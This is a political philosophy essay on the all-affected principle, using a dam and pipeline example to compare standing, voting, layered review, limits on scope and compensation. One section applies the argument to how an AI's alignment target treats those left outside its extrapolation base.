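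Before the decision, standing has to depend on possible effects. Owen's method, which looks at the choice between listed options, gives standing to both the farmers and the villagers, but it leaves the town some control over who can complain. If the pipeline would cross a moor in a third county, the people there have no standing until the council lists the pipeline as an option.

Mistakes about who has standing are still less harmful than mistakes about who gets a vote. Suppose 1,000 people claim the dam will flood them, and only 200 are right. A court can check a map and dismiss the other 800 claims. An official who gave all 1,000 a vote in a secret ballot couldn't remove the 800 extra votes afterwards. Standing gets people only a hearing, so it makes sense to grant it generously. Leaving people out is more serious, because someone who doesn't know the water will reach her won't come forward.

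Some effects can't be undone, so a complaint made after the dam is built can win the farmers money but can't restore the valley. To protect the valley, the court must be able to halt the dam while it hears the case. Suppose that waiting costs the town 10, and that an unjustified dam would cause a net loss of 30, because the farmers lose 130 and the town gains 100. Waiting is worth it if the chance that the dam is unjustified is above one in three. If the farmers would lose 300 instead, the net loss is 200, and waiting is worth it if the chance is above one in twenty. Someone other than the council should estimate that chance.

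People not yet born can't come to court before the decision, and, as Goodin observes, they can't vote on it either. He notes that the all-affected principle concerns *interests*, so a guardian can act for people who can't act for themselves, if the guardian knows what is good for them and is willing to pursue it. We usually look for a guardian among family and close friends. That works for children alive today, but nobody alive today is that close to the people of 2150, so the problem of who chooses the guardian returns.

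### Checking an AI's target against outsiders' wishes

Developers must decide how to treat outsiders before they fix an AI's alignment target, and they may not be able to change the target afterwards. Suppose they build an AI to follow the idealised wishes of everyone in an extrapolation base, but leave cattle out because a cow's idealised wishes are so hard to work out. To be fair to the cattle, they require the AI to check that the cattle would accept a plan before carrying it out.

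The safeguard requires the work that designers hoped to avoid by leaving outsiders out of the base. To find out whether a cow would accept the plan, the AI has to model what the cow would want if it could understand the plan, which is as difficult as including the cow in the base. If the model is crude, the plan may pass the check only because the model can't represent the cow's objections. This is an inference from how such targets would work, and their designers don't make this argument. If it is right, designers can't use the difficulty of modelling outsiders to justify leaving them out of the base while also promising to do only what those outsiders would accept.

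Modelling someone's wishes doesn't make them a member. A general may model an enemy's wishes in great detail in order to defeat him. Membership depends on what happens when the model predicts a rejection:

- If the AI drops any plan that outsiders would reject, they have a veto. In a base of 12,200 people, a group of 200 makes up less than 2 percent. The same 200 outside the base, with a veto, could stop everything.
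- If the AI drops a plan only when outsiders could *reasonably* reject it, their reasons count and their wishes don't. They have something like the farmers' right to go to court, except that the AI is also the judge.

A fixed limit would need much less modelling. An AI can follow a rule against torturing anything that can suffer if it knows what can suffer, without knowing what the sufferer would want after years of reflection. But such a rule covers only the harms its writers thought of. Developers could also keep the ability to change the target if somebody sees the effects and complains. This would help outsiders only if the developers had to listen and a later correction could repair the harm.

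### Who reviews the reviewer?

A court that can overrule the town may itself judge badly, so it may need a second court to check it, and the second may need a third. Waldron's point about final courts rests on this regress.

The regress depends on the assumption that somebody must stand at the top. Pettit associates that assumption with Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes, who wanted a single sovereign above the ordinary law. He contrasts it with the older republican idea of a mixed constitution, which the historian Polybius admired in Rome. The consuls ran the government, but they needed the support of the senate and had to persuade the tribunes not to use their veto. Each body could check another, and none stood above the rest.

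The dam case could work similarly if the town and the valley lie in the same state. The court checks the town, and the state legislature can change the law the court applies. The farmers vote in state elections, so they have some influence over their own protection. The dilemma is partly right, because the farmers are safer as members of the state, but they don't have to be members of the town. Farmers across a national border would share no legislature with the town, and would have to rely on a treaty or on their own government.

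Each additional reviewer also brings a smaller benefit than the last. Suppose that each reviewer independently lets an unjustified dam through 30 percent of the time, and that such a dam causes a net loss of 30. The first reviewer prevents an average loss of 21 (0.7 × 30), the second another 6.3, and the third only 1.9. If each review costs 5, only the first two are worth having. Reviewers may also reject justified dams, which is a further reason to limit their number.

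The calculation fails if the reviewers share a bias, because they will approve the same dams. A different kind of reviewer is a better use of money than another level of review. The regress can therefore stop without a perfect judge, once the next reviewer would cost more than the mistakes it would catch.

Somebody must still appoint the reviewer. If the town and the valley's farmers each name one judge, and those two choose a third, the farmers help create the panel that judges the town. This gives them some say in the procedure, but their judge can't simply vote for what they want, at least if the panel has to publish its reasons.

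### Goodin's alternatives to a wider franchise

Goodin saw a world electorate as only one possible response to outsiders' claims, as the title of *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* indicates. If a democracy can't include everyone it affects, it can limit what it decides or pay those it leaves out.

Goodin separates the range of a democracy, meaning who takes part in it, from its scope, meaning what it may decide. In an ideal world he would not limit the range, but he thinks democracy's own principles would still limit the scope. His example is that a democracy may not take people's lives, liberty or property without due process of law.

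Unlike voting or standing, a limit on scope avoids decision-dependence completely. A rule against flooding inhabited land protects whoever lives there, so nobody has to list the people it protects before the town decides. But it would forbid even a fully justified dam, and it would do nothing for the villagers unless someone had also thought of wells. Like Cabrera's constitutional rights, it also needs an outside court to enforce it, and someone other than the town should write it. The eighteenth-century radical John Trenchard, whom Pettit quotes, said that people are slaves where their magistrates "choose their own Rules". The farmers would be in that position if the town could repeal the limit whenever it wanted water.

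Compensation instead lets the town build what it likes but makes it pay for the damage afterwards, when everyone knows who suffered it. If the dam is worth 100 to the town and the town must pay the farmers their full loss of 130, the dam would leave it 30 worse off, so it won't build. The council then reaches the right decision even if it doesn't care about the farmers. But if the council assesses the damage itself, it will offer 91, build the dam, and leave the farmers 39 short, so compensation also needs an independent assessor.

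Money also can't replace everything. A farmer whose parents are buried in the valley may think no sum would be enough, but a rule of compensation lets the town take the land anyway. Compensation is weaker protection than a limit, and for some losses it is the wrong kind. It is probably the better choice for small, replaceable losses, such as a field that floods once in ten years.

Goodin's 2024 chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* returns to the idea of giving outsiders votes, but in a new, higher tier of government with limited authority. Everyone whom a state affects or subjects to its laws across its borders would have a vote there, while local voters would still decide local matters. For the dam, this might mean a river authority elected by the town, the valley and the villages. The farmers would be members of the authority, and the town would keep its own electorate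 for everything else.

Goodin wants such a body to deal with a wide range of subjects. He argues that one person, one vote is fair when people's stakes even out, so that those who have most to lose on one question have less to lose on others. Stakes don't even out on a body that deals only with water, where the farmers might have their homes at stake every time while most townspeople were voting about their bills. Giving the farmers heavier votes would require someone to measure what each person stood to lose, and anyone asked would have a reason to exaggerate.

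Warren also rejects heavier votes, for a different reason. People see equal votes as public recognition of their equal worth, so they would take unequal votes as a sign of different classes of citizen. He would keep votes equal and let people with more at stake make greater use of other powers, such as organising, protesting and going to court. He points out that the elected branches of the United States government failed to address civil rights for about a century after the constitutional amendments that followed the Civil War. Progress came when activists organised, changed public opinion and gained standing in the courts. But such powers, like Stewart's open procedures, tend to favour those with more money, education and time.

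A river authority would have outsiders too. If the town, the valley and the villages all vote for the pipeline, the water will come from a lake whose fishermen have no vote in the authority. The fishermen will want to know who decided that the authority should not cover the lake.
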